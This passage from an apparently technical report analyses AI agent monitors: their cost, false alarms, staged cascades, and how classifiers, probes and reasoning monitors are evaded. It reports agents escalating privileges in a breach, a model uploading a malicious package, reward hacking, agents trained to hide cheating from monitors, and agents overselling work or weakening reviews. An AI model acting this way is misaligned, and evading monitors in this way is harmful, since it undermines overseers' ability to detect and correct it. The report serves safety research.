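Responding within an hour can still limit the damage. Redwood Research gives the example of a stolen API key, a code that lets its holder run up charges on someone else's account. The money already spent is gone, but the owner can stop further losses at any time by disabling the key. Stolen login credentials may do no damage at first, but the longer an intruder can use them, the more there is to clean up. In the Hugging Face breach, which was of this second kind, the agents went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers within about a day. Pausing the agents an hour after the first intrusion would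 not have undone it, but would probably have left much less to repair.

Later review also costs money, especially after something has gone wrong. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI to examine about 1,300 transcripts from the incident, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. That covered a full investigation, including the agents' message board, so it is a poor guide to the price of routine review.

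Delay matters most for live failures, the quick and hard-to-reverse harms described earlier. Redwood Research points out that agents inside AI companies often have access to both the internet and sensitive source code, so an agent could plausibly leak company secrets already. It suggests using blocking monitors selectively, especially for agents whose permissions would allow such harm.

Selective blocking would make even slow monitors practical. If only 10 of the 200 actions in a session could do irreversible harm, checking only those 10 with SafePred before they run would add 77 seconds instead of 26 minutes, and a cheaper monitor could review the rest afterwards. The developer would have to identify the risky actions in advance, which is easy for creating a public link or sending an email. It is harder for shell commands, because the same tool can list the files in a folder or delete them.

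## How each kind of monitor can be evaded

A monitor that checks every action can still miss harmful ones. An agent may misbehave in a way the monitor's developers didn't anticipate. It may also act to avoid detection, because an attacker is steering it or because its training rewarded it for going unnoticed. How well a monitor handles these cases depends on what it relies on, which differs between kinds of monitor.

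### What each kind relies on

A precomputed classifier relies on its training examples, and Gleipnir's included no attacks designed to evade a monitor. On the six benchmarks where Gleipnir 27B tied with Claude Opus 4.6, training closed more than half of the gap between the underlying Qwen model's score and a perfect score. On attacks designed to evade monitors, training closed only about a twentieth of that gap, raising pAUROC@20 from 0.263 to 0.299.

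A probe relies on the model's internal activations keeping the same meaning when the input changes. Ferrao and Kumar trained probes on the activations of their two monitors as they read short programs, half of which had a hidden backdoor. They then tested the probes on other programs, each in a harmless and a backdoored version, with the same accusation of a backdoor added to both. The probe on the 4-billion-parameter monitor still separated the two versions with an AUROC of about 0.95, although the AUROC of the monitor's own verdicts fell to 0.58. The probe on the larger monitor almost always rated the harmless programs as more likely to contain a backdoor, giving an AUROC below 0.05, while the monitor's verdicts stayed above 0.95. Ferrao and Kumar have no explanation for this reversal. They also cite earlier research showing that activations can be reshaped to evade the monitors that read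 them.

A reasoning monitor relies on the text it reads, and the agent writes much of that text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) recounts one of these cases, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later ran its offline monitors on the record of this case. They flagged about 1% of the actions when the record included the model's reasoning and about 50% when it did not, although nobody had designed that reasoning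 to fool a monitor.

At least one monitor should still be able to read the agent's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor did better when it could read a strong agent's reasoning, and OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning would have given early warning of the Hugging Face breach.

Classifiers also read text, and Ferrao and Kumar's experiment with added text allows a rough comparison. The scores below are pAUROC@20. The two Gleipnir monitors answered in one pass, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol ran at low reasoning effort.

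| Monitor | No added text | Irrelevant text | Accusation of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleipnir 4B | 0.690 | 0.360 | 0.143 |
| Gleipnir 27B | 0.818 | 0.578 | 0.934 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.860 | 0.783 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.965 | 0.797 | 1.000 |

Irrelevant text lowered the scores of all seven monitors in the experiment. Scores fell by 0.23 to 0.43 for the four monitors that answered in one pass, and by 0.03 to 0.17 for the three that ran with some reasoning. This suggests that reasoning helps a monitor ignore such text, though the reasoning monitors were also different models, and one of them had a score of only 0.636 to begin with, which left little room for it to fall.

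Including a request for a harmless verdict in a program made the monitors more likely to flag it. At a threshold that flagged at most 2% of ordinary harmless programs, both Gleipnir monitors flagged every harmless program that contained such a request.

A look-ahead monitor depends on its model of the environment. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a wrong forecast can make an unsafe action look acceptable, and that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the world model predicts too optimistically. A gate that returns actions for revision gives an agent several chances to find such an error. If each harmful proposal had an independent 5% chance of a falsely reassuring forecast, at least one of ten would get through about 40% of the time. A low limit on attempts matters more when the agent may be hostile. None of the evasion tests described below included a look-ahead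 monitor.

### Harm split across sessions

All these monitors also depend on having the relevant evidence. A plan made of harmless-looking steps is harder to recognise when the steps are spread across separate sessions and the monitor reads only one. Ferrao and Kumar tested this on a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, in which up to three agents worked on the same code one after another, with no memory of earlier sessions. In the attack runs, each agent received one step of a three-step sabotage plan.

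Given each session separately, Gleipnir 27B flagged 70 of the 93 attack sessions and none of the honest ones, so the individual steps often looked suspicious by themselves. But the agents completed the whole plan in only 4 of 46 attack runs, and most of the flagged sessions belonged to attacks that failed. In the larger of the two pilot studies, Gleipnir 4B gave lower scores on average to sessions that passed the benchmark's own quality check (0.61) than to sessions that didn't (0.83), so the most competent attacks may be the hardest to detect.

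The benchmark's own monitors read only the changes to the code. When the goal was to gain extra privileges, the monitor given the changes from all sessions scored 0.947, and the monitor given a single session's changes scored 0.641. When the goal was to steal model weights, the all-session monitor scored 0.545 and the single-session monitor scored 0.818. Neither difference is reliable, because each goal had only seven attack runs and three honest runs.

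### Forty attacks designed to evade monitors

SleightBench contains 40 transcripts of coding agents that secretly pursue a harmful goal. People designed the attacks to exploit blind spots in the strongest monitors, and half of them always evaded Claude Opus 4.6, even with extended thinking. Each attack transcript has a harmless counterpart, and several pairs differ by a single token.

Ferrao and Kumar ran the monitors in this table, all of which answered in one pass. The last column shows the share of attacks that scored higher than all 43 harmless transcripts.

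| Monitor | pAUROC@20 | 95% interval | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.734 | 0.597–0.867 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.515 | 0.328–0.709 | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.402 | 0.261–0.571 | 0% |
| pplx-decider v1.3 | 0.397 | 0.279–0.531 | 27.5% |
| Gleipnir 27B | 0.299 | 0.192–0.451 | 20% |
| Gleipnir 4B | 0.209 | 0.112–0.347 | 7.5% |

All the monitors that cost less than $2 per 1,000 evaluations scored between 0.19 and 0.40. Their intervals overlap too much to rank them, but Terra's interval is above all of theirs. Terra costs about 20 times as much as Gleipnir 27B. Price is a poor guide to strength, though, since GPT-6 Sol costs twice as much as Terra and did worse.

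The share of attacks caught is even less certain, because the threshold depends on the single highest-scoring harmless transcript. Kimi K3 caught nothing because it gave its highest score to a harmless transcript. Ferrao and Kumar follow the benchmark in calling this threshold a 1% false-positive rate, but 43 harmless transcripts are too few to establish a rate that low. A monitor that wrongly flags 7% of harmless runs would still flag none of 43 about one time in twenty.

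Terra, like Gleipnir, answered with one decision token and wrote no analysis, so its lead over the cheap monitors doesn't show that reasoning monitors are better. The lead most likely comes from the strength of the model.

Longer thinking helps some models catch these attacks. Najt and colleagues, who created the benchmark, ran six models with little or no thinking and then with more, and Ferrao and Kumar reproduce their results at a 1% false-positive rate. More thinking raised the share of attacks caught from 14% to 50% for GPT-5.5, from 28% to 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 19% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 2% to 16% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7. Thinking lowered Qwen models' scores on the written plans in *PreAct-Bench*, so its value seems to depend on both the model and the kind of evidence.

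GPT-5.5 caught 15% of the attacks when Ferrao and Kumar read its verdict from one token, and 14% when Najt and colleagues had it write a rationale without thinking. Only longer thinking made a difference, which hints at how much analysis is needed. The two teams used different procedures, so the similar rates could be a coincidence.

The monitors that caught the largest shares of attacks could also run code while they read, for example to count the lines in a file. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 62% of the attacks this way, about twice as many as with thinking alone. Some of these attacks evidently depend on facts that a monitor can check more reliably than it can infer. Nobody has published a result for Terra with thinking or tools on this benchmark, so it is unknown how far the advantages add up.

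### Reward hacking by unfamiliar agents

A monitor can also miss harm that nobody designed to evade it. Ferrao and Kumar tested theirs on runs in which 15 agent models solved programming problems with ambiguous instructions. In 124 runs the agent fitted its program to the visible tests, a form of reward hacking, and 1,823 runs were legitimate. Each monitor used the threshold at which it flagged about 1% of harmless runs on the six earlier benchmarks.

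Gleipnir 27B flagged 28% of the hacks and 1.1% of the legitimate runs. Its larger teacher, Kimi K3, flagged 53% of the hacks but also 6.0% of the legitimate runs. Kimi K3's extra catches may come more from a looser effective threshold than from a better ability to tell hacks from legitimate runs, because the two monitors ranked the runs about equally well (pAUROC@20 was 0.673 for Gleipnir 27B and 0.652 for Kimi K3). Gleipnir 4B flagged only 2% of the hacks.

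More than half of the hacks came from one problem, and it is debatable whether they count as hacks. The agents wrote a correct general solution and added the expected sample answer to it, because several answers were valid but the test accepted only that one. Gleipnir 27B flagged 3% of these hacks and 60% of the hacks on the other problems.

Showing the monitor the agents' own messages did not help with the disputed problem, even though the agents often admitted in those messages what they had done. On 23 hacks with such messages, Gleipnir 27B's median score fell from 0.29 to 0.22. The agents had explained why they added the sample answer, and the monitor rated the hacks as more acceptable with the explanations included.

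### What happens when agents train against a monitor

Cheap monitors are attractive for training agents as well as for watching them, because a training run may need a verdict on every attempt. Suppose a developer gives the agent a reward of 1 when its program passes the tests and the monitor does not flag the run, and 0 otherwise. Let $h$ be the chance that honest work passes and $R$ the monitor's recall on hidden cheating, which always passes. If false alarms are negligible, hidden cheating earns more than honest work whenever

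$$1 - R > h$$

If honest work passes 30% of the time and the monitor flags 90% of open cheats but only 20% of hidden ones, the average rewards are 0.3 for honest work, 0.1 for open cheating and 0.8 for hidden cheating. Training reinforces whatever earns the most, so the agent learns to hide its cheating, whether or not it has anything like an intention to deceive. The monitor would need to catch more than 70% of hidden cheats to make honesty the better strategy, and even more on harder tasks, where honest work passes less often.

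Griffin and colleagues measured how much such training can weaken a strong reasoning monitor. The monitor was GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, with a prompt OpenAI had used in production. After each run, it read the whole transcript, including the agent's reasoning. The agent, Qwen3.8-27B, worked on cloud infrastructure while pursuing a hidden harmful goal. Before training, the monitor missed 0.5% of the agent's successful attacks. It missed 5.1% after about 5,500 practice runs and 20.8% (95% interval 12.5% to 29.6%) after about 22,000.

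The agent trained against other models in the monitor's role, but what it learned also helped it evade GPT-5.4, so keeping a monitor secret is only a partial defence. The learned behaviour carried over less well to general software tasks, where GPT-5.4 missed less than 1% of the trained agent's attacks.

This monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of attacks on the infrastructure tasks, depending on which attack method Griffin and colleagues used. Testers who tried only the simplest method would have judged it nearly perfect. The team made little progress for several weeks before finding three ways to evade it.

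Developers can cause similar damage unintentionally. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes, warned that monitoring an agent through its written reasoning may be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what it writes, using both as rough indicators. Reinforcement learning can increase that control, and OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. A monitor that reads only actions would not lose evidence in this way, although a more capable agent may also be better at disguising its actions.

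The damage may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model for reasoning that carries information about its output. This doesn't require training the model against a monitor. They tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to pass visible tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. Cheating fell substantially, and the share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. According to the paper, the model shifted towards correct solutions that it could already produce. The method might help less on tasks that a model can't solve honestly.

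### Comparing monitors under equal pressure

Strong models have done better than cheap ones so far, but the results don't show which kind of monitor is hardest to evade. SleightBench targeted the strongest monitors of the time, Griffin and colleagues attacked a single reasoning monitor, and the agents in the reward-hacking test weren't targeting any particular monitor.

A fair comparison would build a classifier, a probe, a reasoning monitor and a look-ahead monitor from the same base model, and set each to flag the same share of the same harmless runs. Testers would then attack each monitor separately with the same budget, because attacks refined against one may miss another's weaknesses. They should report recall at several budgets. A monitor whose recall falls from 95% to 40% under attack is a worse safeguard against a determined agent than one whose recall falls from 80% to 70%, although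 it would score higher on an ordinary benchmark.

The attacking agent should also be at least as capable as the monitor. Griffin and colleagues note that their attacking agent was weaker than the monitor, whereas most frontier agents are at least as capable as the models that monitor them.

Test attacks only stand in for what a real agent might do. Transcripts from these tests can contain signs of the testers' instructions, such as an agent mentioning a "side task" that no user requested, which can make the attacks easier to catch. Griffin and colleagues know of no published test attack that reproduced the simulation reasoning in Anthropic's incident. Testers should therefore also replay recorded incidents through every kind of monitor, and explain why they expect success against test attacks to carry over to the agents they will deploy.

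## False alarms and monitoring in stages

Developers can make a monitor harder to evade by lowering its threshold, but this also flags more honest work. Because honest sessions greatly outnumber harmful ones, even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### When harm is rare

If a share $\pi$ of sessions is harmful, a monitor with recall $R$ and false-positive rate $f$ has a precision of

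$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}$$

On its six benchmarks, Gleipnir 27B had 87.4% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. At those rates, it would flag about 10,000 of every million harmless sessions and miss 12.6% of the harmful ones.

| Harmful sessions | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 437,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 17,480 | 9,800 | 64% |
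| 1 in 1,000 | 874 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 87 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The ratio of true to false alarms is easier to work with:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R}{f}$$

The first factor depends only on the traffic and the second only on the monitor. For these rates $R/f$ is 87.4, so if there is one harmful session for every 9,999 harmless ones, the monitor will raise 114 false alarms for every true one. Better recall would hardly help, since even a monitor that caught every harmful session would have a precision of only 1% at that base rate. To get back to 64%, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.005%, or one harmless session in 20,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 60,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms, but Gleipnir's six benchmarks contain only 6,395 trajectories.

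How often agents cause harm depends on whose agents the developer is watching. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI behaviour lab Transluce, measured this in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model checked each transcript for overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversold its work if, for example, it reported that all tests had been converted after deleting one that wouldn't convert. It evaded monitoring if it weakened a review process without permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production.

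Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%, compared with 0.0% and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. At these rates, the monitor in the table would have a precision of about 63% for monitor evasion in the public sessions. Its precision in Transluce's traffic would be 2% or less, because a rate that rounds to 0.0% means at most one session in 3,671. A company can't assume that another company's base rate applies to its own agents, even if both use them to write code.

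The judge is also a monitor, so its false alarms can inflate the measured rate. If it wrongly labeled 1% of harmless sessions as severe, false alarms would make up more than half of the 1.9%. But the judge found at most one severe case of evasion in Transluce's 3,671 sessions, so its false-positive rate on that traffic must have been very low. Zhang also designed the procedure to avoid false positives in severe cases. The judge could still have had a higher false-positive rate on the public sessions.

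These behaviours are mostly shortcuts and unjustified claims. Deliberate sabotage is presumably much rarer, and a monitor for it may have to detect behaviour that occurs at the lowest rate in the table, one in 10,000, or less often.

### How false alarms build up over a session

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in an honest session of 200 actions is

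$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

Suppose 2% of sessions are harmful and the monitor flags all of them, but it also flags so many harmless sessions that only about 2.3% of flagged sessions are harmful. A reviewer would find harmful sessions nearly as often by picking sessions at random.

Assuming independence is pessimistic here because consecutive checks cover nearly the same transcript, and a monitor that misreads a folder name at one step will probably misread it at the next. If its errors cluster in a few sessions, far fewer than 87% of honest sessions will have an alarm. In the extreme case, where the monitor flags either every action in an honest session or none, the figure is 1%. The rate per action doesn't show where in this range a monitor falls, so developers have to measure the rate per session directly.

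The same build-up can make a useless monitor look good. A monitor that flagged 1% of all actions at random would raise at least one alarm in 87% of 200-action sessions, whether or not they were harmful. If a benchmark counted any alarm in a harmful session as a catch, the monitor's recall would be 87%. Its false-positive rate per session would also be 87%, so neither figure means much alone.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what it triggers. In Claude Code's auto mode, the user is told about refusals only after three in a row or twenty in a session. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, three wrongful refusals in a row would occur in about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 harmless actions. The actual rate must be higher, because an agent tends to try something similar after a wrongful refusal.

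### Setting the threshold on whole runs

A developer can limit false alarms per run by choosing the threshold from whole runs. An honest run triggers an alarm if its highest score reaches the threshold, so the highest score is the only one that matters. Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds this way. They run the monitor on $n$ safe trajectories that they kept out of training, record the highest fused score $M_i$ in each, and sort these values from lowest to highest. If $\alpha$ is the share of safe runs that they are willing to interrupt, the threshold for holding an action is the $k$-th value:

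$$\lambda_{\text{hold}} = M_{(k)}, \qquad k = \min\big(\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,\ n\big)$$

With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, $k$ is 95. A new safe run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and it exceeds the 95th value only if it takes one of the top five. Its chance of a false alarm is therefore 5%, regardless of how long the runs are or how strongly the errors within a run depend on each other. DreamGuard uses the same procedure to set its threshold for blocking an action, but applies it to the immediate-hazard score with a stricter target.

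The rule needs at least 99 safe runs to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 1%. With only 30, the formula inside the brackets gives 31, but there is no 31st value, so the rule uses the highest of the 30. The chance that a new safe run exceeds this value is 1 in 31, or about 3%.

The runs used to set the threshold also have to be safe. A developer who uses ordinary traffic may include harmful runs that nobody has noticed. If 2% of the runs are harmful and the developer sets the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 1%, the monitor will miss about half of the harmful runs, even if it scores all of them above every safe run.

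The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. Longer runs give the score more chances to cross the threshold. If a threshold produces alarms in 5% of 20-step runs and the errors are independent, it will produce them in about 40% of 200-step runs. A change of task can matter just as much. With thresholds calibrated on SafetyDrift, DreamGuard flagged a far larger share of safe runs on the other three benchmarks, up to 29.4%. Lin and colleagues suggest that recalibrating on a little data from the new setting could help.

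The target can also overstate how much false alarms disrupt safe runs. For their live test with a GPT-5.1 agent, Lin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6, which allows false alarms in 60% of safe runs like those in the calibration set. The agent still completed nearly as many harmless cases as it did without a monitor. The live runs lasted at most six steps, which may be one reason so few of them triggered an alarm that kept the agent from finishing.

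Good calibration sets the balance between a monitor's misses and false alarms, but it doesn't improve the trade-off between them, which can be steep. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues found that ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe driving runs at a threshold of 0.3 but had a false-positive rate of 75% at 0.5.

### Cheap monitors first

Many developers now combine precomputed classifiers and reasoning monitors in a cascade, although the arguments for each treat them as alternatives. A monitor that takes little compute checks everything, and one that takes more examines what the first one flags. The rarity of harm is a good reason to do this. If the stages make independent errors, their $R/f$ ratios multiply. Two monitors with ratios of 87 and 20 would together have a ratio of 1,740, which at a base rate of one in 10,000 raises precision from 0.9% for the first monitor alone to about 15%.

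OpenAI has built a long cascade for its internal agents. In March 2026, as Tarre reported, a single reasoning model stood between its coding agents and the human reviewers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists four automated layers before the human response:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes.
- Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
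- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.

Each layer that clears harmless cases saves work for the next, and human reviewers are the scarcest resource. A company with a million sessions a day and a 1% false-positive rate would have about 10,000 false alarms daily. Reviewing each day's alarms would take more than 1,600 hours at ten minutes each.

OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat it. The audits are especially relevant to a cascade because they can reveal cases that the early layers cleared.

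### What a cascade catches and costs

Suppose the first stage has 90% recall and flags 5% of sessions, and the second stage catches 95% of the harmful sessions it receives. Together they catch

$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 85.5\%$$

of harmful sessions. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of checking one session with each stage, the average cost per session is $c_1 + 0.05\,c_2$. At the prices that Ferrao and Kumar give for Gleipnir 27B and Claude Opus 4.6, that is about $5 per thousand sessions, compared with $95 for sending everything to Opus.

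If 200 of 10,000 sessions are harmful, the first stage flags 500, of which 180 are harmful and 320 are not. The second stage catches 171 of the 180. If it also wrongly upholds 5% of the 320, people receive 187 alarms, 91% of them correct. The first stage alone would give them 500 alarms, 36% of them correct.

The 95% has to be the second stage's recall on harmful sessions that the first stage flagged, which may differ from its recall on all harmful sessions. The same harmful sessions are usually easy for both stages to detect, so the second stage has higher recall on the flagged ones than it would overall. The harmless sessions it receives are those the first stage flagged by mistake, and the second stage is more likely to flag these than ordinary harmless sessions. A developer who multiplies the two stages' false-positive rates, both measured on ordinary traffic, will therefore underestimate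 the number of false alarms.

The savings from a cascade also depend on whether the second stage reviews single actions or whole sessions. A first stage that flags 5% of actions would flag at least one action in nearly every 200-action session if its errors were independent. If the second stage judges only the flagged actions, it runs on just 5% of all actions. But if any flag makes it reread the whole session, it would read almost every session, and the cascade would save almost no computation.

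### Claude Code's two stages

Claude Code's auto mode is a two-stage cascade. The first stage outputs a single token, and the second writes out its reasoning. A separate probe defends against planted instructions. According to Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026), the probe scans tool outputs, which the classifier never reads, before the agent processes them.

A company can adapt three parts of the classifier's instructions, according to the blog gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post. The first part defines which domains, code repositories and cloud storage count as internal, and by default includes only the current repository. The second contains more than 20 rules against actions such as leaking data, weakening security or bypassing review. The third lists exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares. A company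 can fix many false alarms by editing these parts, without changing a threshold. For instance, if the classifier keeps blocking uploads to the company's own storage, the company can list that storage as internal.

gu-log also reproduces the error rates that Anthropic measured on three sets of actions.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls: wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
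| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

By these figures, the reasoning stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, leaving 0.4 out of 8.5. It also wrongly clears about 11% of the real overeager actions that the first stage had correctly flagged (0.83/0.934, or 89%, remain flagged) and about 4% of the synthetic thefts. The 11% is very uncertain because it is based on only 52 real cases.

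Suppose 10 actions in every 10,000 are overeager. The first stage alone would catch about nine of them and block 849 harmless actions. About one action in twelve would be refused, which few users would tolerate from a coding agent. With both stages, auto mode would catch about eight overeager actions and block 40 harmless ones, so adding the reasoning stage misses roughly one more overeager action but avoids about 800 wrongful refusals. Still, only 17% of the refusals would be correct. If one action in 10,000 were overeager, only 2% would be correct. That is tolerable because the agent only has to try again after a wrongful refusal, but refusals this unreliable would be a poor basis for alerting a security team.

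Backslash Security, a software-security company, argues that the classifier is almost certainly better than the person it replaces, who approves 93% of requests. That may well be true, but the 93% approval rate doesn't establish it, because a careful person would also approve nearly all requests when nearly all are harmless. A fair comparison would measure the share of overeager actions that users approve.

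### Checking what the first stage cleared

A cascade gives no direct information about what its first stage missed, because nobody looks at the sessions it clears. Developers can send a random sample of these to the second stage. With the 90% and 95% figures used earlier, a 5% sample adds

$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.475\%$$

to recall, raising it from 85.5% to just under 86%. The sample also nearly doubles the second stage's work, from 5% of all sessions to 9.75%. As a way of catching more harm, this is a poor use of money. A developer who wanted more catches would do better to examine the sessions that scored just below the threshold.

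The sample is much more useful for estimating how much the first stage misses. In a million sessions with a base rate of 2%, the first stage flags 18,000 harmful sessions and misses 2,000. The second stage confirms 17,100 of the flagged ones. The random sample contains about 100 of the missed ones, of which the second stage finds 95. Because the sample covers a twentieth of the cleared sessions, the developer multiplies 95 by 20 and estimates 1,900 misses. The first stage's estimated recall is then

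$$\frac{17{,}100}{17{,}100 + 1{,}900} = 90\%$$

which is correct. The second stage's own misses cancel out, provided that it is as good at recognising harm in the cleared sessions as in the flagged ones. That is doubtful when both stages have the same weakness, and the estimate will then be too optimistic.

Base rates also complicate the measurement. The sample has about 47,400 harmless sessions, so a second stage with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 474 of them alongside the 95 harmful ones. Counting all of these as misses would put the first stage's recall at about 60%. Someone has to check the flagged sessions, by hand or with a more reliable investigation, before using the count.

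If only one session in 10,000 is harmful, the method fails. The first stage would miss 10 harmful sessions in a million, and the sample would contain only 0.5 of them on average. For harms this rare, a developer has to rely mainly on planted attacks and recorded incidents, which show whether the monitor catches known kinds of harm but not how often unknown kinds occur.

### The cheap stage's blind spots

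The usual objection to cascades is that the second stage can't catch attacks the first stage doesn't flag. Even if the second monitor in the example were perfect, the system's recall could not exceed 90%. The limit is much lower when an attacker exploits the first stage's weaknesses. Gleipnir 27B caught 20% of SleightBench's evasive attacks at its strict threshold, so a cascade that used it as the first stage at that threshold could have caught at most 20%.

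BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of auto mode on 128 scenarios based on four maintenance jobs: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting build files. The prompts varied in how precisely they identified the target, how much damage a mistake could do and how risky the environment was. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 253 actions. Claude Opus, with human verification, judged that 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of these (81%) through. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions.

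Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, which missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones among them. Together with the other published counts, this implies that it received 91 overreaching actions and let 64 through. The other 51 overreaching actions never reached it, because a rule that needs almost no compute had already let them pass. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have missed 36% of the overreaching actions in this test.

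The 81% comes from situations the testers chose, in which the limits of the user's permission were hard to judge, so it doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. Anthropic's 17% comes from actions in real sessions, and BestHub notes that the two figures don't contradict each other. The test is better evidence of where misses arise. In Anthropic's own data, 17% of overeager actions got through, and the reasoning stage accounted for 10.4 of those points, compared with 6.6 for the quick filter. The quick filter does limit how many overeager actions the system can catch, but the system may fall some way short of that limit for other reasons.

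Defenders of cascades can also reply that critics are comparing them with something few developers can afford. A developer with the budget to run the expensive monitor on only 5% of sessions would catch 4.75% of the harmful ones by choosing sessions at random, and 85.5% by using a cheap monitor to choose them. Random selection would do as well only if the cheap monitor were no better than chance. The cheap monitor could do worse than chance against an attacker who knows its blind spots, so developers have good reason to reserve part of the budget for random checks.

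Developers can also lower the first stage's threshold, since a false alarm there triggers another check instead of an interruption. Anthropic's first stage flags 8.5% of harmless calls, which would be far too many if each one were refused. A lower threshold helps catch harmful actions that look slightly suspicious, but it does little against attacks that get the same scores as harmless work. A first stage that flags 10% of harmless work will catch only 10% of those attacks.

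For such attacks, adding a second low-compute monitor that relies on different evidence is more promising. For example, a probe could run alongside a classifier that reads the transcript. If the second monitor catches half of the attacks the first one misses, the first stage's recall rises from 90% to 95% and the cascade's from 85.5% to just over 90%. A developer has to measure how often the two monitors miss the same attacks. The usual assumption that their errors are independent would give a much higher estimate of the gain.

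Random checks can eventually expose a blind spot that an agent keeps using. In the example, each harmful session that the first stage clears has a 4.75% chance of discovery, so after 15 such sessions there is a slightly better than even chance that the second stage has caught one. The developer can then add the case to the first stage's training data. But later detection doesn't undo the harm if the first session leaked the model's weights. Developers can send actions with such consequences directly to the second stage, regardless of the first stage's result, as with the selective blocking that Redwood Research recommends.

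OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes monitoring as one of several defences, alongside training models to behave well, sandboxing them and blocking dangerous uses. A sandbox without internet access prevents a leak even if every monitor misses the attempt. But these defences can fail together, as in the Hugging Face incident, when the sandbox leaked while the monitors were off.
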